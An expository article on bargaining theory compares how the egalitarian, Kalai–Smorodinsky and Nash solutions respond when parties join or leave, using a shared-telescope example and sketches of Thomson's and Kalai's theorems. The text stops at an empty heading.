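# How the egalitarian, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash bargaining solutions respond when parties join or leave

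## The bargaining problem, three rules and the newcomer condition

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties share the gains from an agreement when each would prefer a different agreement. A solution is a rule that selects one agreement in every such situation. The egalitarian, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions are the most prominent of the many that economists have proposed. Most of the theory assumes a fixed set of parties. Since the early 1980s, the economist William Thomson and others have studied how the solutions change when parties join or leave, and in particular whether any existing party can gain from the arrival of a newcomer who adds nothing to what is shared.

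Suppose that two research groups, A and B, share 100 nights on a telescope. A night is worth one unit of utility to A and half a unit to B, whose instrument is slower. If the groups cannot agree on a schedule, the telescope stands idle and both get nothing. A third group, C, then joins. It has an equal claim to observing time but no telescope of its own, so A or B must give up nights if C is to have any. It would be odd if A ended up with more than it had before, because B would then have to give up nights to both A and C. Whether this can happen depends on the bargaining rule.

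### The model

The standard model comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Roth's *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1977) restates it for two players as a set of points in the plane, each giving the players' utilities from a feasible agreement, and one further point for the status quo. The model is the same for n parties, except that each point has n coordinates.

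The *feasible set*, written S, contains every combination of utilities that the parties can reach together. In the telescope case, x is A's utility and y is B's. The outcome is (100, 0) if A observes on all 100 nights and (0, 50) if B does. Splitting the nights gives the points on the straight line between these two, and leaving some unused gives the points below it. The feasible set is therefore the triangle of non-negative pairs with x/100 + y/50 ≤ 1.

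Four assumptions about S recur throughout the theory.

- S is compact, which means that it is bounded and includes its own boundary. No party can get infinite utility, and a "highest feasible point" always exists.
- S is convex: if two outcomes are feasible, so is every point on the line between them. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the usual reason, which is that parties can agree on a lottery. A couple who cannot choose between the park and the movies can toss a coin, and each partner's expected utility is then the average of the two.
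- S allows *free disposal*: any party's utility can go down without affecting the others. A can leave one of its nights unused and B's schedule stays as it was.
- S contains at least one outcome that is better for every party than no agreement.

The *disagreement point* lists what each party gets if the talks fail. The telescope example sets it to zero for everyone, which loses no generality for these three rules because each depends only on the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

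A *solution* F assigns to every feasible set S a single point F(S) in S, and Fᵢ(S) is party i's payoff at that point. When the number of parties can vary, F needs a wider domain than Nash gave it. Driesen (2016), in *Truncated Leximin solutions*, uses the now standard set-up, in which there is an infinite pool of potential parties and F is defined for every finite group from the pool and every feasible set that group might face. The same F then applies to A and B alone and to A, B and C together, so it makes sense to compare A's payoffs in the two cases.

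The model describes a negotiation only by its feasible set and disagreement point, so every rule discussed below treats two negotiations that share both as the same problem, however different they are physically. Kıbrıs notes that critics of the theory have objected to this. Nash meant his solution as a prediction of what rational bargainers would agree on, but many later authors read a solution as a recommendation that an impartial arbitrator might make. Which reading one adopts affects how one judges the axioms, since a property that looks fair in an arbitrator's rule may be a poor description of how people haggle.

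### The three rules

The *egalitarian solution* selects the highest feasible point at which all parties gain equally. Formally, E(S) = (t, …, t), where t is the largest number for which that point lies in S. In the telescope example, t/100 + t/50 = 1 gives t = 33.3, so the outcome is (33.3, 33.3). Because B needs two nights for each unit of utility, B gets about 67 nights and A gets about 33.

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives every party the same fraction of its maximum feasible utility. Party i's maximum is aᵢ(S) = max {xᵢ : x in S}, and these maxima together form the *ideal point* a(S), which is usually infeasible because the parties cannot all have their best outcome at once. The solution is K(S) = λa(S), where λ is the largest fraction that S allows. In the telescope example, the ideal point is (100, 50) and the largest feasible λ is 1/2, so the outcome is (50, 25) and each group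 gets 50 nights.

The *Nash solution* N(S) is the feasible point that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ. Because S is convex, there is only one such point. When there are two parties and the boundary is smooth, any small move along the boundary from the Nash point that raises one party's utility by one per cent lowers the other's by one per cent. In the telescope case, the product xy is largest at (50, 25). Taking one night from A there lowers A's utility by 2 per cent and raises B's by 2 per cent.

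So the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions give the same outcome on this set, and on every two-party set with a straight boundary running from one party's best outcome to the other's. They differ when the boundary bends unevenly. Kıbrıs's running example is a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. In one version, the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is the square root of t, so the candidate gains less from each further increase in the tariff. The Nash solution selects a tariff of one third, which gives the Union 0.67 and the candidate 0.58. Each side's ideal payoff is 1, so equal fractions of the ideal are also equal amounts, and both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and the egalitarian solution select a tariff of 0.38, which gives each side 0.62. In another of Kıbrıs's versions,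 the payoffs are 2(1 − t) and t. This is the telescope triangle shrunk by a factor of 50, and the outcomes shrink by the same factor, to (2/3, 2/3) for the egalitarian solution and (1, 1/2) for the other two.

### The basic axioms

An axiom here is a property that a solution may or may not have. In bargaining theory, Nash introduced the method of listing properties that seem desirable and then finding which solutions have them all.

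*Weak Pareto optimality* rules out any outcome that could be improved for every party at once. If x = F(S), then S contains no y with yᵢ > xᵢ for every party i. *Pareto optimality* is stricter: S contains no y with yᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every party and yᵢ > xᵢ for at least one. The two conditions can differ when one party can gain without the others losing. Suppose A and B could observe at the same time without interfering with each other, so that the feasible set is a rectangle in which A gets at most 100 and B at most 50. The egalitarian solution selects (50, 50). This is weakly Pareto optimal because B cannot get more than 50, but it is not Pareto optimal because (100, 50) is feasible and gives A more without giving B less.

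*Anonymity* means that the parties' names do not affect their payoffs. If σ relabels the members of one group as the members of another group of the same size, then F(σ(S)) = σ(F(S)). Anonymity implies *symmetry*, which means that all parties get the same payoff when every permutation of them leaves S unchanged. All three rules are anonymous.

*Scale invariance* concerns the units of utility. The utilities in the model come from preferences over lotteries, which fix a utility scale only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. A scale-invariant rule is unaffected by the choice of unit. If S′ results from S by multiplying each party's utility by a positive number λᵢ, then Fᵢ(S′) = λᵢFᵢ(S). The egalitarian solution lacks this property. Suppose we measure A's utility in units twice as large, so that 100 nights are worth 50 to A, as they are to B. The egalitarian solution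 now gives each group a utility of 25, or 50 nights, whereas in the old units it gave A only 33 nights. Neither the telescope nor the groups' preferences have changed. Anyone who uses the egalitarian solution must therefore hold that the parties' units of utility are comparable.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* applies when options disappear. It requires that if S′ is a subset of S and F(S) still lies in S′, then F(S′) = F(S). In *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (2022), Thomson notes that Nash did not name the property, and prefers the more neutral "contraction independence" because whether the lost alternatives are irrelevant is the point in dispute. In the telescope example, suppose that B's instrument can use only 80 nights, which caps B's utility at 40. The egalitarian outcome (33.3, 33.3) and the Nash outcome (50, 25) remain feasible, so neither rule changes its choice.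 The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does change, because the ideal point is now (100, 40) and the largest feasible equal fraction of it is five ninths, which gives (55.6, 22.2). B loses because its highest possible utility has fallen, even though the old agreement was still available. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had argued in 1957 that a lopsided cut like this should affect the outcome, and Driesen traces the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to that criticism.

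| Axiom | Egalitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto optimality | yes | yes | yes |
| Pareto optimality | no | with two parties only | yes |
| Anonymity | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | no | yes | yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | no | yes |

### When a party joins or leaves

All of these axioms apply to a group whose membership stays the same. *Population monotonicity*, the newcomer condition, links groups of different sizes. Let P be the original group and Q the enlarged one, consisting of P and one or more newcomers. Let T be the feasible set of Q, and let S be what the original parties can reach when the newcomers get zero:

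S = {x : (x, 0) is in T}.

The condition is that Fᵢ(T) ≤ Fᵢ(S) for every party i in P. No original party gets more in T than in S.

The definition of S gives the phrase "no new resources" its exact meaning. If C values a night as A does and we write z for its utility, the three groups face the set x/100 + y/50 + z/100 ≤ 1. Setting z = 0 gives the old triangle, so C has added a claim and changed nothing else. Authors often describe S differently, as the projection of T, which takes every outcome in T and ignores the newcomers' payoffs. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989), a chapter of a book by Thomson and Terje Lensberg, points out that the two descriptions coincide under free disposal. This is because one can lower the newcomers' payoffs to zero in any outcome in T without changing the other payoffs, so whatever the original parties receive alongside the newcomers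 they could also have received without them.

Real newcomers often bring something. Thomson (2009), in *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population*, acknowledges this, and also that a newcomer's mere presence may alter what the others can do. He isolates the case of fixed resources because he thinks it reveals a lot about the merits of the rules. Suppose that C arrives with 50 nights on a second telescope. With C at zero, A and B could now share 150 nights, so the relevant S is the larger triangle x/150 + y/75 ≤ 1. Population monotonicity allows A and B to do better than they did with their old 100 nights, but neither may do better than it would if the two had all 150 nights to themselves.

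With the number of telescope nights fixed, the egalitarian solution gives A and B 33.3 each before C arrives and gives all three groups 25 each afterwards. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions both go from (50, 25) to (33.3, 16.7, 33.3), which gives each group a third of the nights. A and B lose under every rule, so all three rules satisfy the condition here. They also satisfy it on other triangular feasible sets of this kind, but the Nash solution violates it on some feasible sets with other shapes.

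The same inequality applies to departures. If Q faces T and some parties withdraw, giving up their claims and taking nothing with them, those who remain face S, and none of them may end up with less than before. If C drops its application, its nights go back into the pool, and neither A nor B should have to observe less as a result. Driesen, who treats solutions as descriptions of actual negotiations, motivates the condition by arguing that once others have left empty-handed, no rational party that remains would accept less than it was going to get before they left. If a party instead leaves with its agreed payoff, a different axiom, consistency, applies.

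### Solidarity

The moral idea behind the condition is solidarity among the original parties. Thomson and Lensberg's chapter describes a newcomer whose claims everyone recognizes as being as legitimate as their own. Meeting these claims will usually require sacrifices from some of the original parties, but others could gain, which the axiom prohibits. Thomson applied the condition to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in his 1983 article *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, whose abstract states that if supporting an additional agent takes sacrifices, "then everybody should contribute."

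The inequality is weaker than that slogan. It prevents the original parties from gaining, but it does not require each of them to lose something. A rule could take all of C's nights from A and leave B's schedule untouched without violating it. The condition also does not limit how much anyone loses or guarantee the newcomer a share. Even a rule that always leaves everybody at the disagreement point satisfies it, since nobody gains anything. So does a rule that gives everything to whichever party present comes first in the alphabet. Population monotonicity becomes a strong requirement only when combined with axioms that exclude such rules. Weak Pareto optimality excludes the first, and anonymity excludes the second.

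The condition can also be seen as a special case of the "replacement principle", which is how Thomson states solidarity in its most general form in *Fair Allocation Rules*, a survey of the economics of fair division. Under this principle, when circumstances change through no doing of the parties concerned, their welfare should move in the same direction, so that all end up at least as well off as before or all end up at most as well off. Suppose C joins A and B while resources stay fixed. A and B could have had without C whatever they get alongside C, so if the rule had already put them at a Pareto optimal point, C's arrival cannot benefit one of them without hurting the other. The principle therefore requires that neither of them gains.

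In bargaining theory, the "population" in "population monotonicity" is the list of parties. Political scientists use the same term for an unrelated property of methods for apportioning seats in a legislature. It requires, roughly, that a state not lose a seat to another state whose population is growing more slowly. In that setting, the list of states is fixed and the number of people in each state varies.

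### Who built the theory

For 25 years after 1950, many economists regarded Nash's solution as the main one, if not the only one. *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a fixed number of agents*, another chapter of Thomson and Lensberg's book, attributes this to the elegance of Nash's axioms and to the strategic model from which he derived the same outcome. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky challenged this view in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), which showed that a set of four axioms different from Nash's also leads to a unique two-person solution, one that Raiffa had already described in 1953. Kalai gave the egalitarian solution its axiomatic basis in 1977.

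Thomson then let the number of parties vary. In 1983 he published two theorems, the one on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and another in *Problems of fair division and the Egalitarian solution*. Both combine population monotonicity with weak Pareto optimality, equal treatment of parties in identical positions, and continuity (small changes in the feasible set produce only small changes in the outcome). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies these conditions and scale invariance, and the egalitarian solution is the only one that satisfies them and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Thomson and Lensberg (1989) gathered these results into a general theory of bargaining with a variable number of parties, which also gave the Nash solution a new foundation based on consistency.

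## The case for equal gains

Both groups must consent to any agreement on the telescope, however fast their instruments are. One argument for the egalitarian solution is that each party contributes the same thing, its consent, so each should gain the same amount. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, state this principle as equal compensation for cooperation, with utilities compared across people, and extend it to situations where smaller groups can also make their own deals.

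Another argument for the egalitarian solution is that no other feasible outcome gives the worst-off party more. If every party could get more than its egalitarian gain, free disposal would make a higher equal gain feasible too. At (50, 25), B gets 25 but could get 33.3 without falling behind A. A has no matching complaint about (33.3, 33.3), since A can get more only if B falls behind. Driesen connects this priority for the worst-off with John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the less advantaged.

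The third argument concerns newcomers. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2005), in *Impartiality, priority, and solidarity in the theory of justice*, give the example of parents who divide their time among their children. When another child is born, each older child should get less time, and it would be unfair if one of them got more. This cannot happen under equal gains. If a gain of t for everyone is feasible in the enlarged group, it is also feasible for the original parties alone, because free disposal lets the newcomers' payoffs fall to zero. The largest equal gain therefore cannot rise when newcomers bring no new resources.

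When a newcomer joins, the original parties all lose the same amount under the egalitarian solution. This is a stricter requirement than population monotonicity, which would let one of them bear the whole loss.

### Thomson's theorem

Thomson proved in 1983 that the egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives, continuity and population monotonicity.

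One direction is easy to prove. The egalitarian solution is population monotonic, as we have just seen, and it treats identically placed parties identically. It is weakly Pareto optimal because if some outcome were better for everyone, a higher point with equal gains would also be feasible. If some options are removed but the highest equal-gains point remains, the solution still selects it. A small change in the feasible set moves the solution only slightly.

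The converse is the surprising direction, and the telescope example contains nearly all of its proof. Let F be any rule that satisfies the five axioms. To find what F gives A and B in their triangle, x/100 + y/50 ≤ 1, we imagine a third party.

1. Suppose that A, B and C can reach any utilities that add up to at most 100, so that x + y + z ≤ 100. The three are in identical positions, so by symmetry they get the same, and by weak Pareto optimality they get 33.3 each.
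2. Now remove every outcome that gives A and B more than the telescope allows, keeping only those with x/100 + y/50 ≤ 1. The point (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) just survives, since 33.3/100 + 33.3/50 = 1. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, F still selects it.
3. Let C withdraw with nothing. The outcomes left to A and B satisfy x/100 + y/50 ≤ 1 and x + y ≤ 100. The second inequality follows from the first, so A and B face exactly their original triangle. By population monotonicity, each of them gets at least 33.3 there.
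4. In the triangle, neither group can get more than 33.3 unless the other gets less. So F selects (33.3, 33.3), the egalitarian outcome.

The general proof has the same steps. Let S be any feasible set for a group P, and let e be the largest equal gain in S. Add newcomers until there are n parties in all. In the set where utilities sum to at most ne, symmetry and weak Pareto optimality give everyone e. Cut this set down to

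T = {x ≥ 0 : x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ ne, and the payoffs of P lie in S}.

Everyone getting e is still feasible, so by independence it remains the solution. When the newcomers get zero, the members of P can reach every point of S whose total utility is at most ne. If n is large enough that ne ≥ M, where M is the largest total utility in S, they can reach all of S. By population monotonicity, each member of P then gets at least e in S.

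This completes the proof whenever (e, …, e) is Pareto optimal in S. But that point may be only weakly Pareto optimal, as in the rectangle where A and B can observe at the same time and get up to 100 and 50. There we know so far only that F gives each group at least 50, so A might still get more. Continuity rules this out. For some small positive δ, let S(δ) be the set formed by adding to S the point at which every party gains e + δ, along with whatever lotteries and free disposal then make feasible.

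The new point is Pareto optimal in S(δ). No point of S gives every party more than e, so there are non-negative weights, not all zero, under which no point of S has a larger weighted sum than (e, …, e). Any lottery that gives some probability to points of S therefore has a smaller weighted sum than the new point, so no outcome in S(δ) gives every party at least e + δ and one of them more. By the earlier steps, F gives everyone exactly e + δ in S(δ). As δ shrinks to zero, S(δ) converges to S, so by continuity F(S) = (e, …, e).

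The number of newcomers the argument needs depends on how unequal the parties' opportunities are. The telescope triangle has M = 100 and e = 33.3, so one newcomer is enough. If B's instrument were so slow that a night was worth only 0.01 to B, the largest equal gain would be 0.99 and the argument would need 99 newcomers. The newcomers don't have to actually join, but the rule must be one that would treat them as the axioms require if they did. This is why the theory assumes an unlimited pool of potential parties.

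The imagined three-party set also could not come from dividing telescope nights, because at (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) A and B use all 100 nights between them and C still gets 33.3. The theorem requires a rule that covers every feasible set of the permitted shape, including sets that don't come from dividing anything.

### What each axiom does

The sets in the proof show where the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions differ from the egalitarian one. The payoffs below are in the order A, B, C.

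| Feasible set | Egalitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parties, utilities sum to at most 100 | (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) | (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) | (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) |
| The same set after the cut | (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) | (40, 20, 40) | (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) |
| A and B alone | (33.3, 33.3) | (50, 25) | (50, 25) |

The Nash solution satisfies every axiom in the theorem except population monotonicity. The last two rows show a violation, with B getting 25 without C and 33.3 with C. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies population monotonicity in this example but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The cut halves the most that B could get, and B ends up with less even though the old outcome is still available.

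Symmetry makes the gains equal. Thomson (1983), in *Truncated Egalitarian and Monotone Path Solutions*, dropped it and found that, for groups of more than two, the remaining axioms essentially leave only the "monotone path" solutions. Such a rule fixes in advance a path along which the parties' payoffs rise together, and selects the highest feasible point on it. The path might, for example, give A two units for every unit B gets. The newcomer condition therefore makes the parties' payoffs rise together but does not fix the rate. The axioms again leave some extra freedom for groups of two.

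Of the five axioms, continuity restricts the solution least. Without it, the other four still require equal gains wherever the equal point is Pareto optimal, and elsewhere they ensure that every party gains at least as much as it would at the equal point.

Critics are most likely to reject the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the theorem has a version that replaces it with a condition called weak stability. *Population Monotonicity, Weak Stability, and the Egalitarian solution* (1989), another chapter of Thomson and Lensberg's book, gives this version. Weak stability requires that if some parties leave with their agreed payoffs and the rest renegotiate what remains, none of those who stay gets less than they had agreed. This is weaker than consistency, which requires that they get exactly what they had agreed.

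In the rectangle, the egalitarian solution gives A and B 50 each. If B leaves with its 50, A can still reach 100, and the egalitarian solution now gives A all 100. This violates consistency but not weak stability, because nobody loses from the renegotiation. On feasible sets where every weakly Pareto optimal point is also Pareto optimal, consistency and weak stability are equivalent when combined with weak Pareto optimality. The second theorem therefore suits someone who doubts that lost alternatives are irrelevant but thinks an agreement should survive renegotiation by the remaining parties.

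### Without efficiency

Weak Pareto optimality is easy to defend as advice to an arbitrator but, as Driesen points out, harder to defend as a description of real negotiations, which often end badly because of delay or because the parties do not know each other's utilities. This is a reason to examine which rules the other axioms allow when it is dropped.

*Truncated Egalitarian solutions* (Thomson, 1984) answered this question. A truncated egalitarian solution sets a cap for each group and gives every member the equal gain or the cap, whichever is smaller. The cap can depend on who is in the group, but it cannot rise when the group grows. Suppose the cap is 30 for any pair and 20 for any trio. A and B could each gain 33.3 but get 30, leaving 10 nights unused. When C joins, the three could each gain 25 but get 20, leaving 20 nights unused. With only 50 telescope nights available, the caps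 would make no difference, since the equal gain would be 16.7 for the pair and 12.5 for the trio.

These rules satisfy all the other axioms in the theorem. Population monotonicity holds because neither the equal gain nor the cap can rise when someone joins. Independence is why the waste takes the form of a cap and not a percentage. A rule that awarded half the equal gain would give A and B 16.7 each in the triangle. Removing every outcome that gives either of them more than 20 leaves (16.7, 16.7) feasible, but the rule would then select (10, 10).

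For groups of three or more, Thomson found no other rules that satisfy symmetry, independence, continuity and population monotonicity. For pairs, the rule may, within limits, favour one member over the other when their equal gain lies between the cap for trios that include them and the pair's own cap. Both must still get at least the trios' cap. The proof above suggests why some freedom remains. It guarantees A and B at least what they would have got in a larger group, so when the larger group's payoffs are capped, the guarantee doesn't cover gains above that cap. The exception disappears if pairs and trios have the same cap.

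Without efficiency (weak Pareto optimality), the theorem's other axioms permit a great deal of waste. Driesen reports that two milder conditions can replace it and still leave only the egalitarian solution. One is that every party gets more than it would from disagreement. The other, homogeneity, is that if everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same number, so are the payoffs. A fixed cap violates homogeneity because it stays the same when all the utilities double. Driesen regards the first condition as hardly controversial but has doubts about homogeneity, which implies that people bargain in the same way however much is at stake.

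### Kalai's argument from growing opportunities

Kalai (1977) gave an axiomatic defence of the egalitarian solution before Thomson did. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* considers a fixed group whose opportunities expand. *Strong monotonicity* requires that nobody lose from this expansion: if S is contained in S′, then Fᵢ(S) ≤ Fᵢ(S′) for every party i. With the disagreement point at zero, the egalitarian solution is the only one that satisfies strong monotonicity, weak Pareto optimality and symmetry.

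The proof is shorter than Thomson's. Kıbrıs gives it for two parties and Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, for any number. In the telescope triangle, consider the square in which A and B can each get up to 33.3 regardless of what the other gets. By symmetry and weak Pareto optimality, the rule selects the corner where both get 33.3. The triangle contains the square, so by strong monotonicity each group gets at least 33.3 in the triangle, and neither can get more unless the other gets less than 33.3. If the equal point is only weakly Pareto optimal, one can enlarge the set S slightly to S(δ), as in Thomson's proof. Strong monotonicity then replaces continuity, because no party can get more in S than the e + δ it gets in S(δ).

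Strong monotonicity is a demanding axiom, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates it. When B's instrument could use only 80 nights, that solution gave A 55.6 and B 22.2. An upgrade that lets B use all 100 nights keeps every old outcome available and adds new ones, but A's payoff falls to 50, so A would have a reason to oppose it. The egalitarian solution gives each group 33.3 both before and after the upgrade.

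Equal gains have a related advantage when a negotiation proceeds in stages. Suppose the groups reach an agreement while the 80-night limit is in force, then treat it as their new disagreement point when the limit is lifted. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they first agree on (55.6, 22.2), which uses all 100 nights and leaves nothing to negotiate later. If they had waited, they would have agreed on (50, 25), so A wants to settle early and B wants to wait. Under equal gains, they reach the same result either way, because equal gains in the first stage plus equal gains in the second are equal gains overall. Kalai called this property "step-by-step negotiations".

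The two defences are related. Samet (1985), in *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions*, observes that monotonicity together with Pareto optimality is stronger than independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the feasible set shrinks, monotonicity prevents any party's payoff from rising, and if the old outcome is still feasible, Pareto optimality prevents any payoff from falling. Someone who rejects independence because lost options can weaken a party's claim should therefore be wary of Kalai's monotonicity axiom too. Vartiainen, for one, concludes that strong monotonicity is too strong.

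### Can we compare the parties' gains?

The main objection to the egalitarian solution is that it is not scale invariant, which in Vartiainen's view makes it hard to justify as an account of how people behave. If the units of utility are arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that two parties have gained equally.

The sensitivity to units is also a practical problem. In the telescope case, A would get 50 nights instead of 33 if it persuaded the arbitrator that each night was worth half as much to it as it had first said. Under a scale-invariant rule, this misstatement would not change the number of nights A gets.

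Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces the dispute to two interpretations of utility. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, utilities are numbers with no meaning beyond the preferences they represent. Under the egalitarian solution, they are amounts of something concrete, such as willingness to pay, so doubling one party's utilities changes the situation and should change the outcome.

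Many disputes have a common measure of gain. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer discuss dividing rescuers' time among earthquake victims, where the measure is each victim's chance of survival, and dividing school funding among children, where the measure is predicted wages. If the telescope groups' utilities stand for the number of stars they can observe, a night is worth half as much to B because B observes half as many stars. Doubling A's numbers would then misstate how many stars A can observe. The arbitrator still has to decide whether stars observed are the right measure of what each group gains.

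Where no such measure exists, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer build one from judgments about who is better off. They choose a reference person and define anyone's welfare as the wealth that would make the reference person equally well off. If a person with a disability has 100 units of wealth and the reference person would be as well off with 60, the first person's welfare is 60. The method assumes that we can make such judgments for any two people at any levels of wealth, which a sceptic denies. It also assumes that everyone is equally badly off with no wealth. This matters because the egalitarian solution equalizes gains over disagreement, and equal gains give equal welfare only if the parties start with equal welfare.

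The judgments can be fairly coarse, however. To find the egalitarian outcome, one needs to know when two parties have gained equally, but not how many times larger one gain is than the other. If we squared both groups' utilities in the telescope case, A and B would still gain equally from the same division of nights. To maximize the sum of utilities, one would also need to compare the size of one party's loss with the size of another's gain.

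Driesen defends utility comparisons on descriptive grounds. Bargainers often start from incompatible demands and move towards each other by mutual concessions, and how much one concedes may well depend on how much the other's concession seems to be worth. Driesen also cites an experimental test of Nash's axioms by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen (1974), which found that subjects did compare utilities. This is evidence that comparisons are relevant to real bargaining, but it does not establish which comparisons an arbitrator should accept as correct.

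It is also doubtful that the alternatives avoid comparisons altogether. A standard graduate textbook, quoted in INET's *Thirteen ways to split a cake*, says that a solution unaffected by units "does not in any way involve interpersonal comparisons of utilities", but we can describe the Nash solution as equal gains at a particular rate of exchange. Along the edge of the telescope triangle, each extra unit of utility for B reduces A's by two. If we therefore count B's units double, the Nash outcome (50, 25) becomes (50, 50), and it also maximizes the weighted total.

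Samet studies the Harsanyi solution, which extends this idea to games where smaller coalitions can act. Its rates of exchange come from the feasible set, whereas the egalitarian solution takes them from outside. Six axioms characterize the Harsanyi solution if the feasible set has a smooth boundary. If the boundary can have corners, where there is no single rate of exchange, the axioms contradict one another. Dropping scale invariance removes the contradiction, and the symmetric egalitarian solution is then the only one that satisfies the other five. Samet interprets this to mean that when the problem does not fix a rate of exchange, the comparison has to come from outside.

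A defender of scale invariance could give up a different axiom, so nobody has to accept outside comparisons because of the theorem. But the theorem does shift the dispute to what should decide how much each party's gains count. In the telescope case, the Nash solution's rate depends only on the speed of the instruments, and one may reasonably ask why speed should decide this.

### When one party is expensive to help

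Even if everyone accepts the comparisons, equal gains can seem too demanding. If a night is worth only 0.01 to B, the egalitarian solution gives B about 99 of the 100 nights and A about one, so each group gets a utility of 0.99. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer describe the familiar criticism of Rawls that equalizing outcomes may require giving most of the resources to those who benefit least from them, which may seem unfair to everybody else.

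A compromise based on an idea of Derek Parfit's gives priority to people who are less able to turn resources into welfare. It requires that no one have both more resources and more welfare than someone else. Combined with solidarity and impartiality, this requirement leads to rules that equalize some index of resources and welfare. At one extreme, the index counts only welfare, and every earthquake victim gets the same chance of survival. At the other, it counts only resources, and every victim gets the same amount of the rescuers' time.

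In the original telescope case, where B is half as fast as A, the first extreme (equal utility) gives B 67 nights and the second (equal nights) gives it 50. Equalizing an index that multiplies nights by utility gives B about 59 nights and a utility of 29.3, and gives A about 41 nights and a utility of 41.4.

All these rules satisfy solidarity, including the one that gives every group the same number of nights, so solidarity alone does not lead to equal gains. Thomson's theorem yields equal gains because a bargaining solution depends only on utilities, and so cannot depend on the number of nights, and because independence of irrelevant alternatives prevents it from depending on what each party might have had.

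## The case for equal shares of what each party could hope for

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution takes account of the most that each party could have had, which independence of irrelevant alternatives excludes from consideration. In the telescope triangle, each group gets half of its ideal utility, or 50 nights. The split would be the same if a night were worth only 0.01 to B, whereas equal gains would then give B about 99 nights. The rule also guarantees each of n parties at least 1/n of its ideal utility, because the parties could always draw lots to decide who gets its best outcome.

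This rule can be applied without comparing A's utility with B's, because a fraction of the ideal has a meaning within each party's own preferences. A party that gets 60 per cent of its ideal utility is indifferent between the agreement and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of its best feasible outcome and a 40 per cent chance of no agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects an agreement that every party values the same as a lottery with some common chance of its own best outcome, and makes that chance as high as possible. An arbitrator could find the chance by asking each party about its own choices.

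We can also describe the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by what the parties give up. It makes each party's relative concession, the share of its ideal utility that it does without, equal and as small as possible. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, report that one motivation for the rule is that it accounts for the fact that helping some parties takes more resources than helping others. They also see a similarity to the philosopher David Gauthier's theory of morality as a bargain among rational people.

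Likewise, when C joins without bringing any nights, A and B each lose a third of what they had. The original parties always lose the same percentage under this rule, whereas under equal gains they lose the same amount.

### The 1975 criticism of Nash

Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed their axioms because the Nash solution can give a party less when its opportunities improve. Suppose two parties can agree on (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.7, 0.7), or on any lottery among these. The Nash solution selects (0.7, 0.7). Now add the option (0.8, 0.65). For any given payoff to the first party, the most the second party can get is at least as high as before. But the product of the payoffs is 0.52 at the new point and 0.49 at the old one, so the Nash solution moves to the new point and the second party drops from 0.7 to 0.65. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at (0.7, 0.7), because both ideal utilities are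 still 1 and no higher equal pair is feasible. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017) use these payoffs to illustrate the criticism in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*.

*Individual monotonicity* rules out such losses. It requires that Fᵢ(S) ≤ Fᵢ(S′) whenever the feasible set grows from S to S′ and the ideal utility of every party other than i stays the same. This is weaker than Kalai's strong monotonicity. For example, it does not prevent A from losing when B's limit rises from 80 nights to 100, because B's ideal utility rises too.

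For two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. Kıbrıs gives a short proof. By scale invariance, we can choose units in which both ideal utilities are 1. Let (k, k) be the highest feasible point with equal payoffs, and consider the smaller set made up of (1, 0), (0, 1), (k, k) and the points that lotteries and free disposal add. This set is symmetric, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality both parties get k. The full feasible set has the same ideal utilities, so by individual monotonicity both parties still get at least k. Since (k, k) is Pareto optimal there, both get exactly k. Kıbrıs notes that Alvin Roth found in 1979 that individual monotonicity can be replaced by a weaker axiom, which requires only that no party loses when the feasible set expands without changing any ideal utility.

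### Why a newcomer cannot benefit anyone

Suppose the newcomers bring no resources, and again let T and S be the feasible sets of the enlarged and original groups. Party i's best outcome in T may give something to the newcomers, but free disposal lets their payoffs fall to zero without affecting i. Party i can therefore get the same utility in S, so every original party's ideal utility is unchanged and aᵢ(T) = aᵢ(S).

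Suppose the rule gives each party a fraction μ of its ideal utility in T. If the newcomers' payoffs fall to zero, the original parties can still have the fraction μ, so the largest feasible fraction in S is at least μ. No original party can therefore get more with the newcomers than without them, which means the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is population monotonic.

### Thomson's second theorem

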